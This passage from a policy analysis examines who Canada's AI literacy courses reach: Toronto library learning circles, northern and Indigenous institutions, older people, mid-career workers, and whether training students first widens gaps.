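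Toronto's public library shows both the appeal and the limits of library courses. WhatsYourTech.ca's *Check This Out* (2025) describes the library's "learning circles", in which a librarian guides a group through an online Google course over four weeks. They are funded partly by a $13 million Google Canada fund, which is the same size as the federal contribution. In-person groups have about 15 people and are often full, and seven groups were running in June 2025. The library also advertises a self-paced course with about ten hours of material. Applicants have to meet eligibility rules and wait for a place, according to Toronto Public Library's *Apply for free online AI training*.

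People clearly want this kind of help, at least in Toronto. But a library that taught the 90-minute public course to 15 people every week for 50 weeks would reach 750 people a year, and more than 1,300 libraries would have to do the same to reach a million. Toronto also has one of the largest library systems in Canada. A village library with one part-time employee could not easily spare that person to learn the material and teach it.

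The open online version planned for later could reach far more people at little extra cost. The hosts would then be most useful for people who won't or can't take a course alone at a computer. Amii should choose hosts to serve those people, even if a big-city partner could fill more seats.

### What each group is offered

The consortium serves some rural and northern communities well. It has seven members in northern Ontario, including Northern College and Confederation College, and University College of the North serves northern Manitoba. Portage College's *Portage Joins Amii’s AI Workforce Readiness Program* presents membership as a way to give rural Alberta "equitable access to skills". These colleges often train people who later work in local clinics, schools and town offices, so what their students learn may spread.

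Yukon University, Aurora College in the Northwest Territories and Nunavut Arctic College are all missing from Amii's list. The territories have few people, but each relies heavily on one public institution for post-secondary education, so if that institution doesn't join, most of the territory's students can be left out. Residents may also depend more on the public course, and some have slow or expensive internet connections.

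**Indigenous communities.** When Google.org made its grant in 2025, Linke named Indigenous institutes among those Amii was ready to support, according to Academica's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute receives $5M from Google to expand AI training*. The Gabriel Dumont Institute, a Métis institution in Saskatchewan, appears to be the only Indigenous-run member so far.

The strategy's section on Indigenous leadership deals mainly with areas such as language technology, cultural heritage and control over data, which may well matter more to many communities than an introductory course. Ottawa funds schools on First Nations reserves, which gives it a more direct role there than elsewhere, but the skills part of the strategy contains no AI literacy measure specifically for those schools. Amii has promised its public course only in English and French, which limits its reach in Nunavut, where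 many people's first language is Inuktitut.

**Older people.** ISED wrote that Canada should close the gap in AI literacy in places that include "seniors' centres", but no action in the strategy's skills section is specifically for older people. They can take the public course, and its lessons on misinformation and privacy could help a grandmother who gets a call from someone using an AI copy of her grandson's voice. She is unlikely to look for a course on AI, though, so whether she takes it may depend on someone at her seniors' centre or library offering it.

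Workers whose jobs are changing can use the federal Training Finder to find short courses, including some on AI for particular industries. Budget 2025 provided $50 million over five years to modernise Job Bank, which hosts the Training Finder. The strategy describes the courses as "free and low-cost", so workers may have to pay for some.

A directory is most useful to people who already know what they need. A 50-year-old payroll clerk may not know whether to study spreadsheets, AI or a different trade, and may have no paid time to study any of them. The public course has a civic focus and may not meet the clerk's needs. The student course is more work-oriented and would probably help the clerk more than it helps many first-year students, but only enrolled students can take it.

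ISED has also promised to assess training for mid-career workers, including those in skilled trades, and to expand employer-led training. An existing federal women's program will support AI literacy in mostly female occupations that AI is likely to disrupt early. Energy workers get much more support than, for example, payroll clerks, who get a search page. Amii now puts federal support for its energy training at $10.4 million for more than 6,000 people, or about $1,700 each.

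### Does starting with students widen the gap?

In the short run, offering the first course to students probably gives a head start to people who were already likely to do well. Students often have little money now, but many will earn more than people who never went to college. The strategy does not break down who already has AI training by age, education or region, but the KPMG–Melbourne survey found that such training is much more common among high earners.

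Canada has roughly 34 million adults. About 8 million (24%) have had some training, and 26 million have not. If a million students finished the course and none of them had been trained before, the trained share would rise from 24% to about 27% nationally, and by 43 percentage points among the country's 2.3 million students. Meeting Amii's earlier goal of 125,000 students a year would raise the national share by less than half a point annually. The student course can therefore create a noticeable gap between students and everyone else, while about 25 million adults remain untrained.

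Starting with students still makes sense because the consortium and a tested course already existed, and colleges can add the course to websites their students use every day. Robert Luke, who runs eCampusOntario, an online learning network for Ontario's colleges, universities and Indigenous institutes, calls post-secondary institutions one of Canada's "greatest strategic assets" for teaching AI literacy at scale. His network has an interest in making that case, since it wants to be a national partner in the work, but it is hard to think of another system that could offer a course to 900,000 people within weeks.

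Students also urgently need AI literacy. Many already use chatbots for assignments, and citing an invented source could get them accused of cheating. They will soon be looking for work, and ISED warns that entry-level roles are shrinking. Colleges also teach recent immigrants, parents returning to work and apprentices in the trades, so not all students are privileged teenagers.

Most of what the course teaches does not give people a competitive advantage over those who have not taken it. A pensioner is no worse off because a nursing student has learned to check a chatbot's sources. A worker might be worse off when applying for the same office job as a recent graduate who took the course, but a three-hour certificate is unlikely to decide who gets hired.

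Starting with students is reasonable if everyone else waits only a few months, but it would be much harder to defend if the public course stayed with a handful of community partners through 2027. Putting that course online may still miss people with less schooling, because free online courses tend to attract people who are already well educated. Amii could check who the course reaches by asking learners optional questions about their age, schooling and the first half of their postal code, and publishing the answers. If few people over 65 or without a college education had signed up after six months, Amii could spend more of the remaining money on in-person sessions for them.
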